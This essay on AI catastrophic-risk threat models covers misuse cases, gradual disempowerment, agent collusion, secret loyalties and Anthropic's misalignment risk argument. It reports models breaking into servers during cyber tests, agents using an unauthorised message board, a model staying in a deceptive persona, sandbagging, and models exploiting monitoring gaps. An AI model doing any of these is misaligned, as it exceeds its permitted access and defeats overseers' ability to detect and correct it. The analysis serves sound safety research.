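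A weapons cell in northern Yemen also used Claude in place of software engineers. It assigned one copy to write guidance code, another to do research and a third to review the code. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon. The company has since developed tests of weapons engineering and of finding people from fragments of information, and reports that models are steadily improving at both. Misuse can therefore lead to new tests, but Anthropic announced these only after the cell had fired its rocket.

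The dating apps would have been hard to catch by testing single conversations. Over two weeks in April 2026, a Chinese studio used more than 4,700 AI personas to talk to at least 25,000 people, while advertising its service as fully human. Its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. Claude occasionally noted the harm in its reasoning, including when users disclosed a serious illness, but stayed in character. Asking Claude to help with a romance scam would not have tested for this kind of misuse, because the studio never described its business that way.

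These harms are off the list mainly because none of them alone is large enough to meet Anthropic's bar for a catastrophe. There is also less need to predict harms that investigators can already observe, and observation can answer questions that a laboratory test can't. For example, Anthropic rates influence operations by how far their content spreads, which the persuasion trials did not measure. The Malaysian operation used several platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence that it had reached genuine communities.

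However, Anthropic can monitor only its own service. The Malian system runs a local model on local computers, so when Anthropic banned the consultant, it cut off the engineering help but not the surveillance. Anthropic's safeguards also let through many requests for surveillance software from two Iranian security units, although Claude refused when the units openly asked it to profile people. If anyone had thought surveillance worth testing, a test before release could have exposed this weakness earlier.

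### Gradual disempowerment

Some researchers describe catastrophes that could happen even if every model passed every test. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies even while each AI system does what its owner asks.

The argument starts from why economies, governments and cultures serve people. People vote and choose what to buy, but institutions also need people's work. In the United States, labour has received around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Employers have to pay workers, who can then buy things, and a government that depends on their taxes has to keep them reasonably productive and cooperative.

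If AI does the work better and more cheaply, those reasons weaken. Firms and states that insist on using people lose out to competitors that don't. The losses also spread from one institution to another, since companies that grow rich from AI can lobby governments and influence public opinion in favour of more automation. Without any AI plotting against them, people may eventually lack the resources to reverse the process or even to meet their basic needs.

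Governments could respond by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues answer that citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. This is a real weakness, but it doesn't show that the plan would fail. Pensioners in many countries live largely on transfers and are still politically powerful because they vote. But those countries still need other people's labour, so the example is weak evidence about a state that needs no human labour.

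A developer can't measure any of this by testing a model before release. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much those systems spend without supervision. For culture and politics, they suggest measuring how much popular content AI produces and how complicated legislation has become, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. They also want some new model evaluations, for example of whether a model can influence people emotionally or create an ideology.

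Income alone would be a poor measure of disempowerment. Suppose people control 90 units of spending in an economy of 100, and later control 180 in an economy of 1,000. Their spending has doubled, but their share has fallen from 90% to 18%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and they expect rising prosperity to hide it.

Even the better measures are ambiguous. If AI makes 40% of a company's purchasing decisions, the AI may be carrying out the managers' wishes more faithfully than their staff did, or the managers may no longer understand what the company buys. Researchers would have to check whether managers can still overrule the system, and what they would lose by doing so. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish helping people from displacing them as an open research question, and acknowledge that there is often no outside reference point for judging how well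 an institution serves people.

The remedies are also largely outside a developer's control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that managing gradual loss of control would depend in large part on how society adopts AI and whether it meets people's economic needs. A safety framework that sets out when a company should delay a model is of little help with this problem.

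### Small harms that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a different slow route to catastrophe, in which many smaller harms leave society too fragile to survive a shock. In the paper's main scenario, years of manipulation, surveillance, insecurity, job losses and rights abuses come first. Then an AI-driven cyberattack, from which a healthier society might have recovered, cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people no longer trust official information, and governments busy with their own crises can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

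Several harms in Anthropic's misuse report would contribute to such a decline, although none is large enough for the catastrophic-risk list. Any rule that judges incidents one at a time can miss large total harm from many smaller incidents. OpenAI's legal framework, for example, applies its $1 billion threshold to single incidents. If criminals used AI to commit 500 separate frauds of $10 million each, the damage would be $5 billion, but no single fraud would meet the threshold.

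Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when a health crisis in one region disrupted economies everywhere. That example supports only half of the argument, because it shows that shocks spread quickly but not that societies can't recover from them.

Critics might also say that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is a reason to build monitoring systems that look for compounding effects and early warning signs, and to simulate how the harms interact. But the paper leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, and until someone proposes some, it's hard to say which observations would count against the theory. A regulator could start with recovery time, by running the same blackout drill every year and measuring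 how long hospitals and payment systems take to recover as they come to rely more on AI.

In its critique of both slow scenarios, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that they depend on AI progress continuing uninterrupted while people lose power. But mass unemployment could lead voters to restrict AI, or leave companies with too few customers to pay for the next generation of models. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to weaken political resistance. It isn't obvious which force would be stronger, and the answer may differ between countries.

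### Many agents together

AI agents can also cause harm together that none of them would cause alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that other surveys of AI risk focus mainly on individual systems. It describes three ways groups of agents can fail. Agents with compatible goals may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may collude when people need them to compete or check one another.

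One of their case studies is collusion between pricing algorithms in the German petrol market. Testing each algorithm separately might miss the collusion. Suppose two petrol stations each earn €100 a day when they compete and €150 when both keep prices high. If one undercuts the other, it earns €180 that day.

If an evaluator tests one station's pricing software against a rival with a fixed high price, the software will undercut the rival, as a good competitor should. But if both stations use software that learns, undercutting may start a price war. The station that undercuts would then earn €180 on one day and €100 on each of the other nine, or €1,080 over ten days. If both stations kept their prices high, each would earn €1,500 over the same period. The two programs could therefore settle on high prices without any instruction to collude, and drivers would pay more.

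To find such effects, evaluators have to run agents together and vary how many there are, what each knows and whether they can communicate. *Colosseum* (2026) attempts to audit collusion among agents that are supposed to cooperate. OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board during the Hugging Face incident, which suggests that such tests are already relevant.

Evaluators can't test every combination of agents, however. Twenty kinds of agent form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and each could be tested on many tasks. Evaluators therefore need a theory about which interactions are dangerous, just as they need one to choose which capabilities to test in a single model.

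### States as users and thieves

Developers often design safeguards to stop a novice or a small group. States are harder to stop, and Anthropic argues in its August 2026 risk report that they don't need AI to build known biological weapons. Mowshowitz objects that making a weapon much easier to build still matters, even if the builder could have managed without help.

Anthropic's misuse report shows what a safeguard designed around novices can miss. In two of its biological cases, researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude to design or redesign toxins. The filters hardly interfered, which Anthropic says was intended, because the filters are meant to stop novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The research may have been peaceful, since similar toxins are useful in medicine.

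When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had harmful uses. Anthropic now thinks the only safe way to offer the strongest biology capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. A vaccine researcher and a weapons researcher can ask the same question, and a filter based only on the request would treat them the same way.

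For novel weapons, Anthropic does consider well-resourced attackers. According to Mowshowitz, it gives each attacker a 1% to 10% chance of attempting to make such a weapon, each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success, and a finished weapon a 5% to 20% chance of being used within a decade. At the top of those ranges, the chance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 1 in 500 per attacker. Anthropic's high-end estimate for all attackers combined is 1 in 50 per decade, which would imply about ten attackers. With 100 attackers, the same assumptions would give about 18%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how many groups count as well resourced, and better AI could increase that number.

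States might also steal a model and remove its safeguards. A low risk rating that depends on filters and account bans would not apply to the stolen copy. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic treats theft by nation states as beyond the scope of its current security standard, which may be a realistic admission that it can't yet stop the best-resourced attackers.

### The contractors without filters

Insiders pose a different problem, because an organisation gives them access on purpose. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking filters for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's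 threat models. Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

When Anthropic discovered the gap, it used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests of the models. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. These findings are fairly good evidence against blatant misuse, but weaker evidence against a careful attacker, who could have split a project into harmless-looking questions, as the weapons developers in the misuse report did.

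The immediate cause was an engineering mistake of the kind any large software company makes. A flag meant for internal use switched off both the filters and the logging that would have helped someone notice. Testing for more kinds of catastrophe would not have prevented this.

But an omission in Anthropic's threat model helps to explain why the mistake lasted eleven months. Anthropic admits that its February risk report did not consider the feedback platforms a risk surface. In the same report, it listed manual vetting of users with filter exemptions among its protections, so it had already recognised that people with exemptions could be dangerous. But it hadn't applied this concern to tens of thousands of contractors who in effect had an exemption. If Anthropic had listed contractors as possible attackers, someone would have had a reason to check which filters applied to them.

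Anthropic has raised its assessment of the biological risk in February from very low to low, and it now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. No capability test would have revealed the gap in the filters, because Claude's abilities were the same with or without them. Evaluators would have needed to send a forbidden request through every route people use to reach the model and check that each one blocked it.

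### The developer as the attacker

The people who control an AI company could also misuse its models. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could stop one if enough of them refused. Replacing them with AI systems would weaken this protection. The paper warns about AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and leaders who keep the most powerful systems for themselves.

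Standard evaluations are poorly suited to detecting a model's secret loyalties because the developer usually runs or commissions the tests, and because they measure what a model can do for a user, not whom it serves. Outsiders would have to examine how the company trained the model and who can give it instructions. To test such an audit, one team could secretly train a loyalty into a model and see whether the auditors detect it.

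Anthropic's threat model for automated research includes a dangerous shift in the balance of power, but the example it gave in August is an authoritarian regime. Its planned safeguards include central logs of AI development, which it would search for suspicious behaviour by staff and for training that departs from its published principles. The logs would probably work better against a rogue employee than against senior leaders, who control them and decide how to respond to anything suspicious. Mowshowitz objects that the planned safeguards do not address the concentration of power.

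Exclusive access already exists to some degree. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that it has no plans to release. Mowshowitz calculates that its lead on the company's capability index is only about a month of progress, though he suspects the real gap is larger. A lead that small probably wouldn't help anyone seize power, but exclusive access would be more dangerous if the gap grew. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can require an outside review of the risk reports, but The Next Web notes that it had not done so by August.

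### The case for a short list

A company that leaves a harm off its catastrophic-risk list may still be working on it. Anthropic says that its usage policy and much of its research, including the work of its Societal Impacts team, address harms outside that list. It also counts its work on labour-market disruption among the benefits of its existence. The usage policy allowed investigators to ban the Malian consultant and the Yemeni weapons cell, and no threshold in a safety framework would have let them act faster.

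Studying a few risks well may also be better than studying many badly, because a missing test is harder to mistake for reassurance than a poor one. The wet-lab trial took eight weeks to examine part of one biological pathway, and a company couldn't repeat that effort for thirty harms. If it tried, many of its tests might fit their threats as badly as xAI's codeword game did.

Other work covers the remaining harms, but research on jobs or surveillance usually comes without the advance commitments attached to a capability threshold, so a worrying result may not affect the next release.

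A short list can also affect which threats a company notices. Mowshowitz worries that companies will treat their chosen examples as the only threats that matter. He compares the eight sabotage pathways to test questions that Anthropic has already seen. If Anthropic designed its safeguards with those eight in mind, their success against the eight is weak evidence of how well they would work against a ninth.

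The list is easiest to defend as a way of deciding which threats justify spending money on difficult tests. Anthropic also uses it to judge whether its work benefits society overall. In February it rated the risk from each of its priority threats as low, and concluded from this that the benefits to society of its continued AI development outweighed the harms. It counted a wide range of benefits, such as informing the public and making safety practices more practical for other companies. A fair comparison would count the harms just as widely, including those to the people whose phones the Malian government can now monitor.

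## Stating the assumptions behind a safety claim

A developer that calls its model safe after testing it for a short list of dangers is assuming, among other things, that the list is long enough. Developers rarely write such assumptions down. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) want regulators to require developers to state their assumptions, and to halt development when a developer can't defend them.

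### From failed tests to a safe model

The argument that developers usually rely on goes roughly like this:

1. The evaluators have considered every pathway by which the model could cause severe harm.
2. A model that can't do the proxy tasks can't do the dangerous tasks either.
3. The evaluators drew out the model's abilities well enough.
4. The model failed the proxy tasks.
5. Therefore the model is safe.

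The test establishes only that the model failed. Barnett and Thiergart think developers have a much better chance of justifying the rest of the argument when the worry is human misuse than when it is an AI acting on its own.

To show that they have considered every pathway to misuse, evaluators need to find all the routes that attackers could find. They can probably do this for amateurs, but a state may know of routes that they don't, and outsiders can't easily judge how capable a state is because that information is classified. Even a perfect understanding of human attackers might not be enough, because an AI system might notice a route that no human has thought of. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart's follow-up paper, gives the example of a language model that has also learned from genomic data and spots a biological threat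 that people have missed.

A proxy task supports the argument only if a model that fails it would also fail the dangerous task. In the water-utility example, a model that can't move from machine to machine might still write an email that persuades a control-room engineer to run the malicious code, so a low score on lateral movement would be weak evidence of safety. Someone who knows how insiders attack could probably rule out most alternatives like this. Barnett and Thiergart don't see how anyone could do so for an AI acting alone, because it might succeed by methods that no human would use.

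The standard for elicitation is also clearer for misuse, because evaluators only have to get more out of the model than attackers could. Evaluators have an advantage when they can test and fine-tune versions without safety training while the public gets only monitored access. They lose that advantage if somebody steals the model or the developer publishes its weights. Glazunov and Brand's twentyfold gain on a cybersecurity benchmark showed that evaluators can miss a lot even with good access.

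For an autonomous AI, evaluators would need to elicit performance close to the model's limit, and they have no way of knowing where that limit is. The model may also be deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). Fine-tuning can counter this where humans have correct answers to train the model on, such as known software flaws, but they can't supply examples of a kind of flaw that nobody has discovered.

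### Models that don't exist yet

Developers also use tests to decide whether they can safely build the next model. They look for precursors, weaker abilities they expect to appear before a dangerous one, and plan to stop or add safeguards if they find any. This works only if the dangerous ability depends on the precursor and there is enough time between the two to act.

Some abilities come in a predictable order. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But Barnett and Thiergart argue that researchers don't understand how abilities arise well enough to establish such an order rigorously, whether the danger is misuse or autonomous AI. A single change in training might produce both abilities at once.

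The time a developer has to build safeguards after a warning depends on how fast models improve. Suppose a developer treats a time horizon of ten hours as a warning and expects danger at 40 hours. If horizons double every four months, it has eight months to prepare. If it tests every three months and needs six months to build safeguards, it could need nine months in total, because a model might pass the warning level just after a test. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the developer would have had 14 months.

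A sudden jump in capabilities matters less for misuse, because the developer can test the finished model and decide not to release it, as long as nobody steals it first. If the danger is the AI itself, testing the finished model may be too late, because a model can do harm during an evaluation, as the models that broke into Hugging Face did.

Barnett and Thiergart are more hopeful about tracking what goes into a model, such as computing power, data and algorithms, if developers have to report it honestly. But evaluators need a forecasting method with a good track record to predict abilities from those inputs, and in 2024 there wasn't one. Forecasting since then hasn't been very encouraging for cyberattack abilities, where new models soon exceeded both of AISI's estimates of the trend.

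### The proposal to halt development

Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish their assumptions with a justification for each, and outside experts to review them. A regulator could then halt development if the justifications were missing or inadequate, or if tests showed that a system was too likely to be dangerous or that a future system would reach that point before adequate security was ready. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability".

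Barnett and Thiergart describe this rule as a practical way to increase transparency. But by their own account, nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions about autonomous AI, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly would have to stop work on every system it considered high-risk because of its autonomy. People who already want frontier development to stop will like this result, but others could reasonably object that no developer can meet the standard.

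One reason to resist such a strict standard is that a test can be informative even when its assumptions are uncertain. Suppose evaluators start with a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. They think a dangerous model would fail the test a quarter of the time, and a harmless one 95% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 6%:

(0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.06

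A regulator might still find 6% far too high, but the evaluators have learned something. If a dangerous model also failed 95% of the time because it was sandbagging, the chance would stay at 20% and they would learn nothing. This is roughly why Barnett and Thiergart are so much more pessimistic about autonomous AI. They still want evaluators to keep testing when the assumptions are shaky, as long as nobody uses the results to argue that the system is safe.

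A developer can also rely on other evidence. If it guards its models well and monitors what they do, it may have a good case for safety even if its capability tests prove little. The rule would have to account for this, or it would penalise developers for one weak part of a stronger argument.

I think the incentives are a harder problem. A developer that admits it can't justify an assumption could have to stop, while a competitor that writes a confident justification might be allowed to continue. Outside review helps only if the reviewers know enough to tell whether a justification is sound. If the rule were voluntary, companies probably wouldn't follow it for long. Mowshowitz expects that if a model crosses a company's threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it.

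### What developers leave out

Many company reports from 2025 omitted most of the argument for their safety claims. OpenAI reported that its o3 model was close to, but still below, the threshold of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. It gave results from four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did well on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain why these results put o3 below the threshold, or what result would have put it above.

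Google DeepMind explained its conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro by saying that the model did not yet help consistently or completely at the key bottleneck stages. This explanation at least refers to a threat model, but the published scores came from six multiple-choice tests with no human comparison, so readers couldn't tell how they supported the conclusion. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons without making clear which of its many results it based that judgment on.

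Readers also had little way to judge elicitation. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research ability, then recalculated it as about 0.72 by giving the model several attempts. The higher figure is more relevant if the threat model involves researchers who can run a model many times and keep the best result. On part of another research test, Anthropic scored an older Sonnet model at 0.21, while METR had scored the same model at 0.51. Anthropic noted that the scores weren't directly comparable, but a reader would want to know why.

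Developers disclose even less about how they would find dangers missing from their lists. Stelling and colleagues gave most of them near-zero scores for this, so they have very little to support the claim that they have considered every pathway.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did better because it explained what would change the company's estimate of sabotage risk. Anthropic would consider serious harm very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed everything the models did. It would consider such harm highly plausible if models routinely did major technical work with as little supervision as senior staff. Readers can compare these descriptions with what happens later. By August, Claude Opus 4.8 was checking proposed changes to Anthropic's code, and Mowshowitz infers that people no longer did most of the reviews.

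### How Anthropic divides up the risk

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report runs to 186 pages, and its case on misalignment has eight numbered claims. A blog post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, explains how the pieces fit together. Anthropic starts with the total expected catastrophic harm from misalignment in two models, Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal one. It then divides the total into three parts, which we can write as

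R = L + U + E

L is the harm from misalignment that arises naturally in training and acts through one of the eight listed pathways. U is the harm from the same kind of misalignment acting through any other pathway. E is the harm from misalignment that a person or an AI deliberately causes, for example by poisoning the training data.

Anthropic divides L further by the kind of misalignment. It counts misalignment as known if there is reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is pervasive if it affects a broad range of situations, so that training or testing should have revealed it, and context-dependent if it appears only in circumstances narrow enough for training and testing to miss. For each kind, the risk is the probability that the misalignment occurs, times the expected harm if it does, times the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

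| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm if it occurs | Fraction not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, combined with expected harm | Low, combined with probability | Low |

Mowshowitz points out that much of this would be true of any model. Stating the assumptions is still useful because critics can now say which one they dispute. He doubts, for instance, that context-dependent misalignment is less dangerous than pervasive misalignment, because the context that triggers it might be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it.

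Several of the low entries depend on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on). If the models can't hide misbehaviour, not seeing any is good evidence that there isn't much. Anthropic's evidence for Claim 1 is that the models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, disguising their actions and choosing when to misbehave. However, this evidence comes from evaluations, where a model with strong covert capabilities might have concealed them. Anthropic lists this possibility as a limitation of its argument and accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

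Another argument is that Anthropic would catch a misaligned model before it did catastrophic damage. The model would probably have to try many times, many of the attempts would happen where Anthropic is watching, and at least one would probably set off an alarm in time for staff to respond. If monitors have an independent 5% chance of catching each attempt, the chance of catching at least one of 60 attempts is 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 95%, but it is only 5% if the model needs just one attempt.

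The attempts may not be independent, though. Anthropic admits that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in its monitoring, and such a model could make all 60 attempts inside one of those gaps. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic was late to discover its models' break-ins during cyber tests. Those tests had less monitoring than Anthropic's ordinary internal work, so the comparison isn't exact, but the incidents are a good reason to doubt that someone would have noticed the attempts.

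### The pathways nobody listed

All the entries in the table concern the eight pathways. For U, Anthropic relies on Claim 7, headed "Threat modeling is sufficient". The argument for it takes up about two pages, compared with about nine for covert capabilities. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* reduces the argument to two points. The first is that Anthropic thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe, and these eight pathways cover the possibilities it could think of. The second is that Anthropic has a strong case that each of the eight is unlikely or that it would detect or prevent the harm. The second point is a reason to believe that L is small, but it does not directly bear on U.

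In February, Anthropic made a narrower claim, that nearly all the catastrophic risk from sabotage would come through the eight pathways or similar ones. That claim was about the share of the risk that the list covers, while Claim 7 is about the amount of risk outside it. As a developer gets better at preventing the listed dangers, the unlisted ones make up a larger share of the remaining risk, even if their amount doesn't change. Suppose the listed pathways account for 95 units of expected harm and everything else for 5, so that the list covers 95% of the risk. If Anthropic then develops safeguards that cut the 95 to 5 and have no effect on the rest, the total falls from 100 to 10, but the list now covers only half of it. Further work on the eight pathways can at most halve the remaining risk.

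The best defence of Claim 7 is that many safeguards should also work against unlisted pathways. A model without harmful goals won't pursue them by any pathway, listed or not. Anthropic also monitors for deception and sabotage in general, as well as for anything connected with the eight pathways. But Anthropic calls misalignment "severe" only if it could contribute to one of its priority pathways, so its claim that severe misalignment is unlikely gives little reason to think that harms outside the list are unlikely. Mowshowitz would prefer a more general definition. He would also have the monitors flag anything they can't interpret, which would give Anthropic some chance of noticing a pathway it hadn't imagined.

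Mowshowitz considers the threat modelling useful and necessary but not sufficient. In his view, Anthropic tends to identify the clearest form of a danger, argue that this form is unlikely, and conclude that the danger as a whole probably is too. This can be reasonable, because a model that can't manage the easiest version of a theft probably can't manage harder ones. The inference fails when the version people can most easily imagine isn't the easiest for an AI to carry out.

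The cyber incidents also raise a problem for Claim 7. Anthropic cited them when it raised its rating of misalignment risk from very low to low, although its argument doesn't directly address cyberattacks. A model that breaks into a stranger's server to finish an exercise isn't obviously following any of the eight pathways. The incidents show that models can misbehave seriously in ways the list doesn't describe well, but none was a catastrophe, so they don't show that U is large. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5's attacks at AISI when it published the report.

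For E, Anthropic argues in Claim 8 that it would be difficult to engineer dangerous misalignment undetected, and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true but finds a gap in the argument about motive. Someone could put a flaw into a model for a limited purpose and accidentally cause something much worse. The motive also looks stronger if we include the attempts to seize power described earlier, since a secretly loyal model could be very useful to its owner.

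The ratings of the parts also have to be consistent with the rating of the total. Anthropic rates E as low, so R can't be very low, however small L and U are. Yet Anthropic writes that its arguments would probably still support a rating of "very low". Mowshowitz objects to this, and observes that nobody has strictly defined "low" or "very low". If Anthropic gave even a rough probability range for each rating, readers could check whether the parts add up.

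### What disclosure achieves, and what to hold back

Anthropic's estimate of U is ultimately a judgement. Publishing it lets readers see how much of the conclusion depends on it, but doesn't make it better founded. Mowshowitz assumed he was reading the best arguments Anthropic could find, and because he had expected stronger ones, he finished somewhat less confident that the risk was low. He still thought better of Anthropic overall for revealing so much. Outsiders can also accept a conclusion while disputing a step in the argument, as METR did with Anthropic's case on automated research.

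A company that publishes its weak arguments exposes itself to more criticism than one that publishes only a rating. A legal duty to disclose would reduce this disadvantage, because its competitors would have to publish their arguments too. This duty, which is part of Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, seems worth adopting even for someone who rejects the automatic halt.

Some assumptions are dangerous to publish. Barnett and Thiergart make an exception to disclosure for anything that would alert malicious actors to new ways of causing harm. A developer can safely say that it assumes attackers will struggle to obtain materials, but it shouldn't name a supplier that fails to check its customers. Mowshowitz's criticism of Claim 8 is similarly guarded. He mentions a worry about whether engineered misalignment would be detected but declines to give the details in public.

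When the threat is an AI, the model may learn from what the developer publishes. In its August report, Anthropic describes weaknesses in its internal monitoring, including some simple ways to disable it. Anthropic had asked Mythos 5 and its internal model to guess the most important weaknesses, and neither named these. A later model could now learn about them from its training data. Mowshowitz wonders whether some of them are traps, which would be clever but would make the report less reliable for human readers.

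In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it removed some passages because they could help people misuse AI and others because they were commercially sensitive. Its technical staff and an internal stress-testing team could read the full text, and the company planned to show it to some outside reviewers. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate.

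Outside review isn't much of a check unless the reviewers have some independence. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review of its misalignment argument, though Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing. For the later review of automated research, Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. Such disclosure lets readers know when part of the evidence is secret without giving attackers anything useful.

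## Testing the threat models themselves

After a developer publishes its assumptions, someone still has to test whether they are true. Evaluators can do this in several ways, even though most of the catastrophes they worry about have never happened.

### Predictions that could fail

The most direct way to test a threat model is to derive a prediction from it and wait to see whether the prediction comes true. Stephen Casper and colleagues' *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Belfer Center, October 2026) examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a terrorist attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur.

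Suppose evaluators predict that attackers will use an open-weight model, because closed models have better safeguards. If the attackers instead use a closed model through an ordinary paid account, the evaluators probably trusted those safeguards too much. But a vague prediction can't be proved wrong, so forecasters have to define its terms beforehand. For example, if one attacker used a chatbot only to translate a manual, people would disagree about whether the attack was AI-enabled.

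Predictions about a first attack may also go untested for years. They describe how an attack would happen if there were one, so even nine correct predictions would be weak evidence about how likely attacks are. And because they all concern one event, a single unusual group of attackers could make several of them wrong at once.

Evaluators learn faster from predictions about the earlier steps in a pathway. In the wet-lab trial, far fewer novices completed the core tasks than the researchers had predicted, so the researchers knew within one summer that they had misjudged something.

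Predictions are most useful where two threat models disagree. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* forecasts that AI's effect on terrorism will be cumulative rather than revolutionary, with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. Someone who expects AI to suddenly give terrorists much more powerful weapons would disagree. Researchers could go through each year's terrorism trials and record what the defendants used AI for. If they found only propaganda and translation over five years, that would support CSIS's forecast, although it would hardly rule out a rare attack that kills thousands.

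### Incident and misuse records

Evaluators can also compare their threat models with what people and AI systems have already done. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes how Boko Haram, a jihadist group based in Nigeria, uses AI in its combat and day-to-day operations. A developer that pictures terrorists mainly as people trying to make a pandemic virus would not test for these uses. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to give conventional attacks similar importance to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and to hire terrorism experts.

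Boko Haram's use of AI is good evidence that the conventional pathway is real. It is weaker evidence that conventional attacks deserve the same priority as pandemics, because most conventional attacks kill far fewer people than developers' definitions of catastrophe require. To set that priority, developers would need to estimate how much worse AI could make such attacks, which they can't do from past cases.

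Records also depend on where people looked. When Anthropic first searched its cyber tests for break-ins, it wanted to disclose them quickly and relied on AI agents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts in which the models had internet access. Staff noticed the transcripts in August while collecting material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in them. The company might not have found it if it hadn't been preparing for an outside reviewer.

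Even a complete record covers only the past. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call inferring future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem. Someone who built a threat model only from the misuse companies had recorded by 2025 would have had no reason to include AI agents breaking into another company to look for test answers.

### Searching without a pathway

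Evaluators can look for surprising behaviour before anyone has worked out how it might cause harm. For example, they could give experienced users a new model for a week with no assigned task, or read a random sample of what the model has done.

Reading a random sample of transcripts can reveal common surprises but tends to miss rare ones. If staff read 300 random transcripts and find none worrying, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the transcripts are worrying, since 0.99<sup>300</sup> is about 0.05. But Anthropic's second search for break-ins covered roughly 481 million transcripts, and 1% of those would be 4.8 million.

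Evaluators need a filter to find rare behavior, and designing one requires a theory of what they are looking for. Anthropic's second search began with an automated filter for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, which selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. This was a sensible way to look for break-ins, but it excluded about 98% of the transcripts from review, so the search would have missed a model that deliberately did poor safety research without going online.

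Open-ended searches are also hard to score, because evaluators have no threshold to compare the findings with and no obvious point to stop. Carpenter and colleagues propose systematically generating and refining catastrophic scenarios, and combining this with quantitative work. Evaluators could apply this approach to a strange finding by writing down how it might lead to serious harm, then estimating how likely each step is. Most findings would probably need no follow-up, but a few might deserve their own tests.

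### Estimating how many pathways are missing

Software engineers also have to decide when to stop looking for faults, so after several people have inspected a document, the project manager wants to know how many faults remain. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, researchers began to estimate this in 1992 with capture-recapture, a method biologists had developed to count animals. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back, then catches a second batch and checks how many have marks. In software, the inspectors' lists of faults take the place of the two catches.

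Evaluators could apply the same method to threat models. Suppose two teams work separately, and each lists every pathway it can think of from an AI model to a catastrophe. The first team lists 20 pathways, the second lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team has therefore found half of the first team's pathways. If it is equally good at finding the pathways that the first team missed, its 15 should be half of all the pathways that exist:

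20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Between them, the teams have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different pathways, so about five are missing.

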